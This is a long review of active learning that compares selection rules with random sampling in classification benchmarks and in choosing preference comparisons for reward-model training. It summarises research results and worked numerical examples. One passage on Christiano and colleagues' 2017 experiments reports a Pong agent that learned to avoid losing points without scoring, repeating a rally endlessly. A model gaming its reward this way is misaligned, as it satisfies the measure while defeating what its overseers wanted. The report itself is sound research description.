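If the true advantage over random sampling is one point of accuracy, half a point of luck in either direction can change the measured label saving from 38% to 21% or 52%. The learning curve also flattens as labels are added, so a tiny gain in accuracy can produce a large saving late in a run. The same one-point advantage saves 23% of the labels at a budget of 100 and 59% at a budget of 10,000.

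The curves may also cross, and then the saving depends on which target the researchers pick. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) recommends publishing both curves and justifying any target. It also suggests two summaries that need no target: the ratio of the areas under the curves over a stated range of budgets, and a speedup factor, which is the fraction of random sampling's labels that the rule needs. The speedup factor assumes that both curves end at the same accuracy.

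### Luck and weak baselines

To measure how much accuracy varied by chance, Munjal, Hayat and colleagues trained 25 networks for each method in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (2020), using five random starting sets and five random initialisations. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 1 to 2.5 points, and no selection method differed significantly from random sampling.

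Many papers average only three runs per method. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.2 points. A rule that is no better than random sampling will then look at least one point better about one time in five, and on the curve above, a one-point lead would count as a 38% label saving. With 50 runs per method, the standard error drops to 0.3 points, and the same rule would look at least one point better less than one time in a thousand.

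Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024) showed the same problem with real results in *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*. They ran margin selection 100 times on Splice, a small dataset where it beats random sampling on average. When they drew groups of three or five from these runs, margin selection averaged below random sampling in some groups. With groups of 50, every group's average was close to the true average.

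More runs don't help if researchers train the random baseline badly. Munjal and colleagues point to two papers whose results for random sampling differ by 13 points, although both used the same settings with 20% of CIFAR-10 labelled. When they randomly distorted the training images and averaged the network's weights from several points in training, random sampling reached 86.2% accuracy with 20% of the images labelled. Without these techniques, it reached 82.6% with 40% labelled. Better training therefore raised accuracy more than doubling the labels did, and it left no noticeable gap between selection and random sampling.

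Even the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, can create an apparent gain over random sampling. Munjal and colleagues tested VAAL, a method that picks the images that look least like the labelled ones. With the Adam optimiser, one network reached 75.7% accuracy when trained on VAAL's images and 74.1% when trained on random ones. With stochastic gradient descent, the figures were 79.6% and 80.1%.

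### Four benchmarks with different winners

Gonsior and colleagues ran by far the largest comparison, in a survey that also measured how similar the rules' choices are. They combined 92 datasets, 28 implementations of selection rules, six batch sizes, three types of model, and 100 combinations of data split and starting labels. The resulting 4,636,800 runs took about 3.6 million processor hours. Across all runs, only the margin-based rules beat random sampling, and on most datasets the rules differed by less than 1%.

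That result somewhat underrates rules that are slow or prone to crashing. Gonsior and colleagues stopped any run that took more than five minutes per round, and scored runs that timed out or crashed as zero. A rule that averages 80% loses 0.8 points if one run in a hundred is scored as zero, and most rules differ by about that much. Some rules may therefore have ranked below random sampling because their software was slow or crashed.

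The ranking also changed with the dataset, the batch size and the way of summarising the curve. The rules ranked quite differently with support vector machines than with random forests, two of the three model types. The starting labels and the data split hardly mattered. This is consistent with the results on luck, because Gonsior and colleagues averaged over so many other settings that luck cancelled out. They stress that this holds only for a large grid. When they drew fewer than about 2,000 settings from their own grid, the rankings often disagreed with the full one. Agreement became dependable at around 4,000, and by their estimate seven of 17 earlier surveys covered fewer than that.

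Werner and colleagues tested fewer datasets but covered images, text and tables, with 50 runs of every experiment. They ranked 11 rules, random sampling and a near-ideal selector that had access to the labels. On a scale where 1 is best, margin had an average rank of 4.8, BADGE 5.1, random sampling 9.2 and TypiClust 11.4. Margin was the best rule on text and tables, and least confidence was best on images. On one set of handwritten digits, only three rules clearly beat random sampling.

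Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023) trained their networks more carefully in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, tuning them before each experiment. They started with as few as five labels per class and kept two of their five image sets aside to test whether the results carried over to new data. BADGE always did at least as well as random sampling, but entropy and BALD sometimes did worse.

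| Benchmark | Data | Repeats | Compared with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonsior and colleagues | 92 datasets of up to 20,000 examples | 100 | Only margin rules better |
| Werner and colleagues | 7 real datasets, 2 artificial | 50 | Most rules better on average, margin most of all |
| Munjal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 25 | No clear difference |
| Lüth and colleagues | 5 image sets | 3 | BADGE never worse |

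Much of the disagreement about which selection rule is best comes from studies testing different rules. Gonsior and colleagues didn't test BADGE, Lüth and colleagues didn't test margin, and Munjal and colleagues tested neither. Werner and colleagues tested both and found them almost equally good.

The budgets differ as well. Munjal and colleagues started with 10% of the images, which is about 500 per class on CIFAR-10, and added thousands at a time. They found no significant difference, but that doesn't rule out a small one. With 25 runs, a true gain of half a point would usually go undetected, though at 1,000 labels on the example curve it would be worth a fifth of the labels. Lüth and colleagues used three runs, which is too few to establish that BADGE is never worse than random sampling.

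Margin and BADGE therefore have the best records, and random sampling is a respectable third option. TypiClust's poor rank doesn't contradict its good results with very few labels, because Werner and colleagues averaged accuracy over the whole budget. On the raw image sets, they also started with 100 labels per class, by which point TypiClust's advantage has probably disappeared.

### Rare classes, repetitive pools and costly experts

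Random sampling is inefficient when an important class is rare. If 1% of a pool is positive, 100 random labels contain one positive example on average, and 37% of the time they contain none. Lüth and colleagues found that selection generally gained more over random sampling on datasets with unequal class sizes, even with small starting budgets and networks trained from scratch. Their main measure on the two new datasets gives every class equal weight, so finding rare examples has a large effect on the score. The gain will probably be smaller for a project where only overall accuracy matters.

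Munjal and colleagues found no such benefit on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100. However, they describe skewing the initial labeled set. If the unlabeled pool stayed balanced, random sampling would have corrected the skew by itself, which may explain the conflicting results.

The potential saving is largest when the aim is to find rare items rather than to train a model. *Autodiscover* (2026) covers abstract screening for systematic reviews. If researchers read abstracts in random order, the expected share of relevant papers found equals the share of abstracts read, so finding 95% of the relevant papers among 10,000 would take about 9,500 abstracts. An ordering that finds them within the first 2,000 would save 79% of that work.

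Recordings of animal sounds are another promising case. *BioDCASE* (2026), a competition on such recordings, compared four standard methods with up to 500 labels on each of four datasets, averaging five runs. Core-set had the largest area under the learning curve, 0.460 against 0.390 for random sampling, though it ranked slightly below random sampling in the benchmark by Werner and colleagues. Long recordings probably contain many similar clips and a few unusual ones, which would suit core-set.

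Still, active learning doesn't always save labels on sound recordings. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* describes a 2018 comparison of seven selection rules on long environmental recordings, where the margin rule was the only one that never beat random sampling. In another study, a rule based purely on diversity had a speedup factor of 1.0, which means no gain.

Most benchmarks use tidy datasets, so they may understate how much selection helps when the pool is repetitive. *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) found that random sampling caught up with selection as the budget grew. In one setup, random sampling was the first method to reach 90% of full-data performance, with 1,600 labels. The paper attributes this to the consistent structure of standard summarisation datasets, and recommends selection mainly for budgets of around 150 labels. But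 messy pools can also make selection worse. According to *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), when selection fails to beat random sampling on text or on data that mix text with images, the contents of the pool are often the reason.

Saving the same number of labels is worth more when each label is expensive. Gonsior and colleagues cite a 2021 price of $6.40 for accurately outlining the objects in one image. At that price, needing 610 fewer labels saves about $3,900, which may cover the cost of setting up the system. At five cents a label, it saves about $31.

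Plain random sampling may be too weak a baseline when experts do the labelling. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) tested methods for outlining structures in three-dimensional medical scans, most of which is background. Taking about two-thirds of the random samples from the foreground raised the average score over a run from 76.7 to 82.3 in one setting and from 84.7 to 87.9 in another. This requires knowing roughly where the foreground is before labelling it. When experts can see that at a glance, a selection rule is worth using only if it beats this version of random sampling.

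### Labels that the curves leave out

Lüth and colleagues tuned their networks on a validation set five times the size of the starting set. With ten classes and five starting labels per class, that means 250 labels for tuning and 50 for training. Tuning helped a lot, since one of their networks reached about 44% accuracy with 200 labels, while a network in an earlier study needed 1,000 to reach the same accuracy.

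Random sampling needs validation labels too, so counting them lowers the percentage of labels saved but not the number. On the example curve, selection with 100 labels matches random sampling with 130, a saving of 23%. If each also uses 250 validation labels, the totals are 350 and 380, and the saving falls to 8%.

Random sampling makes accuracy easier to measure. A project with random labels can repeatedly train on most of them and test on the rest. Selected labels are a skewed sample, so this test can give a misleading answer. Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, reviewed ways to correct for the skew and found none that was reliable. Measuring accuracy in an active learning project therefore requires buying some random labels for testing. In the example, 50 of them would bring the total to 150, more than the 130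 that random sampling needs.

Training settings may also become unsuitable as labels accumulate. In experiments by Lüth and colleagues, networks trained from scratch lost accuracy on two datasets at around 7,000 labels, probably because the team had tuned them only once, on the starting set. Retuning would help, but it adds computing time to a method that already retrains the model every round.

In a survey by Romberg and colleagues, more than half of the respondents would accept waiting up to a day for the model between rounds. Users who found active learning less effective than hoped most often blamed a lack of suitable tools (24%) and the overhead of setting it up (21%).

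Users still rated active learning as effective in 67% of the 33 recent projects, and those in 28 of the projects would use it again. This is good evidence that the method is workable but weak evidence that it saves labels, because a project that labels its data once has no random-sampling result to compare with.

### One budget allows one attempt

A researcher can run ten selection rules on a dataset that already has labels and report the best, but someone with a new dataset can't, because trying five rules with 200 labels each may require up to 1,000 labels. Kottke and colleagues call active learning a "one-shot problem" for this reason, and Lüth and colleagues call the difficulty the validation paradox.

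In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested uncertainty selection, a committee and BALD on four text collections with three types of model. In 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size, at least one of the rules beat random sampling. But a rule fixed in advance did so in only 60.9% of cases, not much better than chance. A short trial at the start may not help choose a rule either, since one that does well early can do badly later.

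A project therefore has to rely on results from other people's data, which is a good reason to prefer a rule that rarely does badly over one that sometimes does very well. Combinations such as REFINE are attractive for the same reason.

### When another model inherits the labels

Lowell and colleagues also tested whether selected examples are still useful to a later model, a question Osborne and Baldridge had left open. They let one model choose the examples and trained another on them. On the text collections, the second model did better with the chosen examples than with random ones in only 37.5% of cases.

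For example, Lowell and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a fifth of the pool to tell subjective from objective sentences. Its accuracy was 86.7% when trained on random examples and 87.6% when trained on examples it had selected itself, but only 85.8% when trained on examples selected by a convolutional network. For finding names in text, however, the selected examples generally helped both models.

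Later models share much more of their training, which could make the transfer easier. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, tested three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on four text collections. They bought 50 labels per round up to 1,500, repeated everything with 20 starting sets, and compared the whole learning curve with that of random sampling. These are the numbers of transfers with each result:

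| Rule | Better than random | No clear difference | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADGE | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Core-set | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Entropy | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| All | 40 | 15 | 17 |

Jelenić and colleagues found that active learning did worse than random sampling in only 2 of 36 cases when the same model selected the examples and trained on them. It did worse in 17 of 72 transfers, where a different model trained on the selected examples. Most of the harm came early. When they ignored the first 500 labels, only five transfers were worse than random sampling and 56 were better. The risk is therefore greatest for small projects, which most need the savings.

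Jelenić and colleagues suggest that BADGE succeeds because the border between classes has roughly the same shape in all three models, and BADGE picks examples along its whole length in every round. Entropy tends to pick clusters of similar examples from one stretch of the border at a time, and each model starts with a different stretch. After enough rounds, entropy has also covered most of the border, and its disadvantage disappears.

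Shared pretraining doesn't always make models interchangeable. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) found that BERT and ELECTRA could not replace each other when selecting examples for a name-finding task, despite their similar size and ability. A team that expects to change models soon should probably use BADGE or random sampling.

### Can language models make selection unnecessary?

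If labels become cheap enough, choosing them carefully has little benefit. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT labelled several kinds of text more accurately than crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The price of 100 human labels would buy about 3,000 machine labels. If those labels were correct, they would cut the error on the example curve from 15.8% to 6.8%. By comparison, selection with 100 labels was worth only 30 extra labels.

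Machine labels come close to human ones in some tests. *From Human Annotation to Automation* (2025) compared the two in active learning for Arabic sentiment analysis and found similar accuracy, sometimes in fewer rounds with machine labels. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) found that labels from a single language model often weren't good enough for real use, but combining several small models gave results comparable to human labelling.

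Selection can still help when a machine does the labelling. In *LAUD* (2025), a system for classifying product names, language models labelled examples about as well as people did. Active learning improved precision by up to 12% over a version without it, which drew its examples from those a model was already highly confident about. These easy examples may be less useful for training than random ones, so the gain over random sampling may be smaller.

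A project may also want a small classifier because running a large model on every text is slow and expensive. Zhang and Takada had GPT-4o label only the selected examples and then trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier kept more than 93% of GPT's performance at about 6% of the time and cost. This comparison shows the value of training a small model but not of selecting the examples, because random examples labelled by GPT might have worked nearly as well.

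*DALL* (2026) cites experiments in which small models trained by active learning outperformed GPT-3.5 with only a few expert labels. Current models are far better than GPT-3.5, so fewer tasks probably need those labels now. The remaining tasks are likely to be ones where the right answer depends on specialist knowledge or a project's own definitions. For example, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* notes that the accuracy of machine labels for hate speech depends on how the prompt defines the term.

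For such tasks, a project could use selection to decide which examples people should label and which a machine can handle. *Next Generation Active Learning* already uses disagreement between labels to detect unreliable ones, and reduces their influence on training. The project could instead send the examples with unreliable labels to people. This would be query by committee with language models as the members. Like other committees, it would tend to miss errors that all its members share.

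## How are comparisons chosen for training a reward model?

Most methods generate several responses to a prompt, predict how a labeller would compare them, and request a label for one pair. Some pick a pair whose outcome the reward model can't predict, because that label should improve the reward model most. Others pick a good response and a bad one, because a clear contrast may train the policy better.

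### What changes when the item is a pair

In classification, the pool is usually fixed and each item is one example. In reward model training, an item is a prompt with two responses, so the number of items grows roughly with the square of the number of responses per prompt. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 pairs. Each label gives at most one bit of information (Zhou and Biyik, 2026, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*).

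The policy can also write new responses on demand, so the pool changes as the policy improves. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and one pair is labelled. The reward model and the policy both train on the new labels after every 64 prompts. A pair worth labelling early in training may be worthless later, because the policy no longer writes responses like those.

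The goal is also different, because a reward model is only a means of getting a better policy. If it ranks two terrible responses in the wrong order, the error hardly matters once the policy no longer produces either of them.

### How much one comparison reveals

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = w·φ, where φ is the list of numbers that a language model computes for a prompt and response. The Bradley–Terry probability that the labeller prefers response A to response B then depends only on w·(φ(A) − φ(B)), so estimating the weights is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu and colleagues explain. Features that both responses share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancel out.

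Fisher information measures how much a label narrows down the weights. For one comparison, it takes three steps to derive:

1. Let p be the probability of A, and let y be 1 if the labeller picks A and 0 if they pick B. The gradient of the label's log-probability with respect to w is (y − p)d.
2. The factor y − p equals 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p. Its average square is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).
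3. The average outer product of the gradient with itself is therefore

information = p(1 − p) × d dᵀ,

where d dᵀ is the matrix of products of every two entries in d.

When two responses have equal rewards, the probability p that one is preferred to the other is 0.5, and p(1 − p) is 0.25. When their rewards differ by 3, p is 0.95 for the higher-reward response and p(1 − p) is 0.045, so learning as much from pairs with the same feature difference would take 5.5 times as many comparisons. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such a pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

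It would be a mistake to conclude that the closest pairs are always best, because responses with a larger reward gap usually differ more in their features. With a single feature of weight 1, the feature difference equals the reward gap, and the information is p(1 − p) × gap²:

| Reward gap | Probability of the better response | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | **0.250** | 0 |
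| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | **0.44** |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

In this case, a reward gap of 3 is about seven times as informative as a gap of 0.5. With many features, the ideal pair has similar rewards for very different reasons, such as a thorough answer that is hard to read and a clear one that leaves things out. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend varied pairs with moderate reward gaps.

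### D-optimal design

D-optimal design chooses the batch of comparisons that maximizes the determinant of the sum of their information matrices. With enough data, this gives the smallest region of plausible weights.

Suppose there are two features and every candidate has p = 0.5. One comparison that varies only the first feature and one that varies only the second give a total with 0.25 and 0.25 on the diagonal, so the determinant is 0.0625. Two comparisons that vary only the first feature give 0.5 and 0, so the determinant is zero, because neither provides any information about the second weight. The determinant therefore penalises near-duplicates, which a sum of separate scores wouldn't do. Another version adds the information from earlier labels to the total. If the uncertainty about the weights is roughly Gaussian, this version is nearly equivalent to BALD, the mutual-information score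 for committees.

There are too many possible batches to check them all, so Shen and colleagues score each candidate by how much it contributes to the determinant of the whole candidate set and select the highest-scoring ones. Two near-copies of an unusual pair would both score highly, so this shortcut protects less against duplicates. For a neural reward model, they use the inputs to its last layer as the features. The current model also supplies the estimates of p, which are likely to be poor when labels are few.

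### Width is not the same as doubt

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that classical design criteria don't fit preference learning. D-optimal design shrinks the overall uncertainty about the weights, and G-optimal design shrinks the largest uncertainty about any one prediction. Both depend on the width of the confidence interval for a reward gap, but not on where the interval lies. If the aim is to predict which response people prefer, a pair whose interval lies entirely above zero needs no more labels, even if the interval is wide.

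Their practical rule picks the pair with the most remaining uncertainty, which is how far the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero:

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|.

Here are three pairs on which the rules part ways:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Interval | Remaining uncertainty | Picked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 to 5 | −1 | G-optimal design |
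| 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 | **0.3** | Zhao and Jun's rule |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 | −0.01 | Entropy or margin |

Only the second pair is still in doubt. Zhao and Jun show how much this can matter by analysing a case in which the pairs share no features and all have a gap of 1 except for one very close pair. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based on width needs about 100/0.1², or 10,000 comparisons, while their rule needs about 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. Real responses share many features, so a label for one pair also helps with others, and the difference would probably be smaller.

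Zhao and Jun also have a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee that it will, with high probability, predict the preferred response correctly for every pair. The main term in the number of labels is the largest value, over all pairs, of

variance of the estimated gap / (true gap)²,

when the labels are divided among the pairs in the best possible way. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case, while this one promises a lower cost on easier problems. They also prove a lower bound for any algorithm with the same guarantee. It is about 0.36 times the main term if no true gap exceeds 3, but only 0.02 times if gaps go up to 6, so "near-optimal" is a fair description only when no pair is very lopsided.

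The guarantee is useless for a large language model because the number of labelled comparisons needed in the algorithm's opening phase grows with the square of the number of features. With 4,096 features, as in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, that phase would require hundreds of billions of comparisons. The practical rule skips it.

The objection also assumes that the goal is to rank every pair correctly. When two responses differ by 0.1 in reward, identifying the better one takes roughly 100 times as many labels as when they differ by 1, yet a policy that learns to write the better response gains only 0.1 in reward. Zhao and Jun do not establish how the reward model's accuracy affects the final policy.

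### Estimating reward uncertainty with many heads

Most of the remaining rules need to know how uncertain each reward is. They usually get this from an epistemic neural network, a network that can produce many plausible rewards for the same response. In Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), *ActiveUltraFeedback*, it consists of a frozen language model, called the backbone, and many small networks, called heads, that each turn the backbone's features into a reward. If the heads give a response an average reward of m with a standard deviation of s, then

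upper bound = m + βs, and lower bound = m − βs.

The user sets β, so these are not confidence intervals with a known error rate.

The heads need two penalties during training. Predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so the heads could agree on every choice while their rewards sit at different overall levels. The first penalty prevents most of this false disagreement by keeping rewards near zero. The second keeps each head close to its random starting weights, so that the heads don't all converge on the same answer.

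Asghari and colleagues use 100 heads and give each one a small random network that is never trained, which keeps the heads different. The backbone learns through a separate head that gives the main reward estimate, and it is frozen only while the 100 heads train. These additions increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

Like other committees built on one pretrained model, the heads can't reveal an error they all inherit from the backbone. Zhou and Biyik replace separate heads with a probability distribution over a small set of directions in which the network's weights can change. They update the distribution after each label with an extended Kalman filter and draw as many reward models from it as they need. They tested this on simulated control tasks, so it is unclear how well it would work for a chatbot.

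### Five ways to pick a pair

Each rule starts with several responses to a prompt and a set of heads that score them. In the formulas, σ(x) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a reward gap of x.

- Maximum disagreement calculates the probability that response i beats response j under each head, and picks the pair for which this probability has the largest variance. Asghari and colleagues call their use of it information-directed exploration.
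- InfoMax, in Melikidze and colleagues' version, picks the pair with the widest range of probabilities, σ(upperᵢ − lowerⱼ) − σ(lowerᵢ − upperⱼ).
- Double Thompson sampling draws a head at random and takes the response it scores highest. It then draws again until it gets a different response, and picks the second one at random if that takes too long.
- DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) takes the best response under one random draw and the worst under another.
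- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest σ(upperᵢ − lowerⱼ), which is the most lopsided result that the bounds allow.

The names are confusing, because Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, use "infomax" for maximum disagreement. The two formulas can pick different pairs. Suppose half the heads give four responses one set of rewards, the other half give another, and β is 1:

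| Response | First half of the heads | Second half | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Maximum disagreement selects the comparison between A and B because the first half of the heads give B a 73% chance of winning and the second half give it 27%. The label will therefore support one half's prediction over the other's.

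InfoMax picks B and C. From the bounds alone, B's chance of beating C could be anywhere from σ(1 − 2.5), or 18%, to σ(3 − 0.5), or 92%. But every head scores B 0.5 above C and gives it a 62% chance, so labeling this pair wouldn't help determine which heads are right. Separate bounds don't capture how the two rewards rise and fall together across heads, which is probably common among responses to the same prompt. The penalty that keeps rewards near zero should reduce this problem but can't eliminate it.

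Double Thompson sampling also picks A and B, since each gets the highest reward from half the heads. DeltaUCB picks B and D, where B has up to a 98% chance of winning. DRTS always includes D as the worst response. Melikidze and colleagues draw each reward at random between its bounds instead of drawing a head, so D would be paired with B about 47% of the time, with A 38% and with C 16%.

Dwaracherla and colleagues prefer double Thompson sampling to maximum disagreement because maximum disagreement can waste labels on responses already known to be bad. It might select two useless answers if the heads disagreed strongly about which was worse. Double Thompson sampling would select only responses that might be the best.

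Selecting for maximum disagreement tends to avoid pairs of responses with the same meaning. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral", and the pair with the least was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

### Close pairs or clear gaps?

Comparing two responses with similar rewards can teach a reward model a lot, but such pairs are hard to judge. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports that labellers typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time. If every pair had the same reward gap and the Bradley–Terry model were right, these rates would imply a gap of about 1.0 to 1.8. Ordinary pairs are thus fairly close already, and selecting even closer ones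 pushes agreement towards 50%.

Bias in the labels is a better reason to avoid close pairs than randomness, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for. Suppose labellers favour longer answers as if the extra length added 0.5 to the reward. If the shorter answer is better by 0.2, it will win only 43% of the time, and more labels will increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong order. If it is better by 3, it will still win 92% of the time.

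The case for choosing pairs with large quality gaps comes mainly from training policies. Melikidze and colleagues based DRTS and DeltaUCB on Geng and colleagues' "delta learning hypothesis", the hypothesis that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is. They tested the policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a reward model. DPO makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. When both are good, it makes a good response less likely even though that response is only slightly worse than the other.

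In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about which prompts to use. They measure how much the predicted probability that one response is preferred to another varies across pairs of responses to the same prompt, and prove that the DPO gradient can't exceed a constant times the cube root of this variance. A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" produces nearly interchangeable answers, so its variance is low and training on it can change the policy only slightly. A request for help with hacking a computer may produce both refusals and instructions, so its variance is high.

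The cube root makes this a loose limit. The average rewards of the four responses above have a variance of 0.103. Removing D cuts the variance to 0.010, about a tenth, but cuts the limit on the gradient only by about half. A high variance doesn't guarantee a large gradient either, so the theorem is a better reason to discard prompts with very low variance than to rank the rest.

If the gap between B and D is so large that B will almost certainly win, a label for that pair provides almost no information, so there is little reason to pay for it. DeltaQwen, one of the methods that Melikidze and colleagues compare, requests no labels at all. It pairs a response from a small model with one from a much larger model of the same family and assumes that the larger model's response is better.

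A system with a separate reward model can use one kind of pair to train the reward model and the other to train the policy. Asghari and colleagues request labels for the pairs with the most disagreement, then train the policy mostly on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest, which needs no further labels. In DPO, the same pairs have to serve both purposes. This probably explains part of the conflict, but not all of it, since DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model in Melikidze and colleagues' main comparison.

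### Combining uncertainty with diversity

Maximum disagreement has the usual problem with batches when it can choose freely among prompts, because it may pick many similar ones. Melo and colleagues dealt with this in 2024 by adding a diversity term to BALD. Their method, BAL-PM, picks the pair with the highest

BALD + β × (log D − ψ(n + 1)/m),

where β now sets the weight of diversity. D is based on the distance from the prompt to its k-th nearest neighbour in the whole pool, so it is large for unusual prompts. The number of labelled prompts within that neighbourhood is n, m is the number of features, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. BAL-PM updates n after every pick, so it can fill a batch without retraining the reward model.

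That update may have very little effect. The first labelled neighbour lowers the bracketed term by 1/m, or about 0.0002 with 4,096 features. A prompt that is 1% further from its neighbours gains 0.01, about 40 times as much. With that many features, the diversity term would mostly favour isolated prompts. These are unlikely to duplicate one another, but some will be outliers, and core-set selection has the same weakness.

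Other methods apply selection rules in sequence. *CoAct* (2026) describes one by Muldrew and colleagues that first keeps the prompts for which the language model's output has the highest entropy, then picks among their response pairs by how certain the model is about the preference. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a similar two-step rule. Outside language models, *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) scores pairs of a controller's trajectories by both uncertainty and diversity.

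The second step of Muldrew and colleagues' method picks the pairs with the lowest certainty, according to *CoAct*, or those with the largest predicted reward gap, according to Shen and colleagues. Because these descriptions conflict, two tests of the method may have used opposite rules.

None of these methods combines several selection rules by voting. Melikidze and colleagues compare nine ways of picking pairs but run each one separately. Voting would also be awkward here, because the rules use different criteria for what makes a pair useful. If a Borda count combines the rankings that maximum disagreement, InfoMax and DeltaUCB give the six pairs in the earlier example, the pair A and B ties for first place with the pair C and D. None of the three rules ranks C and D first, and labelling that pair would mostly confirm that a middling response beats a bad one.

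## Does choosing comparisons beat random sampling for reward models?

Choosing comparisons sometimes beats random sampling, but less reliably than the headline figures suggest. One 2026 study matched standard datasets with a sixth of the labels, but that figure applies to the policy rather than the reward model. Another study reports a tenfold gain, which partly reflects a better training procedure. The one major experiment that tested selection with human labels found no benefit.

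### Mixed results from the start

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. In under an hour, they used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) selected comparisons by drawing ten times as many pairs of clips as needed and keeping the ones on which three reward models disagreed most. When the experiments were repeated with random pairs, the results showed that selection had made performance worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, count an improvement from selection on about three quarters of the tasks. The task's true score decided every comparison in these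 tests, so no label was wrong.

The timing of the labels had a clearer effect. When Christiano and colleagues collected every label at the start of training, the reward model had no data on what the agent learned to do later, and the agent performed poorly. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so the same rally repeated endlessly. Researchers who change both when they collect labels and which pairs they label therefore can't attribute the whole improvement to selection.

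### A negative result with human labels

Gleave and Irving knew of no earlier attempt to select comparisons when fine-tuning a language model. They used 92,858 comparisons in which people had already chosen between two summaries of a Reddit post, and a language model with 417 million parameters. For each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and used a selection rule to pick one, until they had 4,096 labels. They tested three rules:

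- Uncertainty selection picks the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%.
- Variance selection picks the comparison on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most, as Christiano and colleagues did.
- Thompson sampling draws one member of the ensemble at random and picks the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward.

Over five runs, no rule produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random sampling. This was also true with 1,024 labels and when Gleave and Irving tested the reward models on summaries of news articles.

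The experiment left little room for selection to improve on random sampling. When the same language model trained on all 92,858 comparisons, it agreed with the human labels only about 62% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. Five runs were probably enough to detect a large benefit from selection, but they could easily have missed a modest reduction in the number of labels needed.

Randomness in the labels may explain why uncertainty selection failed. When two summaries are about equally good, people's choices between them are close to random, and uncertainty selection keeps picking such pairs. Gleave and Irving found that this randomness varied a lot between comparisons, and they suspect that it often masked the uncertainty that more labels could reduce.

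Variance selection should avoid those pairs. To find out why it failed too, Gleave and Irving ran a second experiment in which they knew exactly how random each label was:

1. They trained one model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth.
2. They drew new labels at random from those probabilities and trained an ensemble on some of them.
3. For each comparison, they measured how much the ensemble's members disagreed and how far the ensemble's prediction was from the truth.

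If the ensemble estimated its own uncertainty well, its members would disagree more where its error was higher. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they started from the same pretrained model. Training the members on different resamples of the data made no significant difference.

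A correlation of 0.36 between disagreement and error is weak but not useless. If both were roughly normally distributed, the comparison with the most disagreement out of 16 would have an error about 0.7 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.8 if it were chosen by its actual error. Poor uncertainty estimates may therefore be only part of the explanation. The model doesn't necessarily learn much from a comparison it predicts badly, and Gleave and Irving point out that all the comparisons may have been about equally informative.

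They also had to choose from existing pairs. A system that can generate new responses, as those in the 2026 experiments could, might find more informative pairs.

### A sixth of the labels for the policy, but not for the reward model

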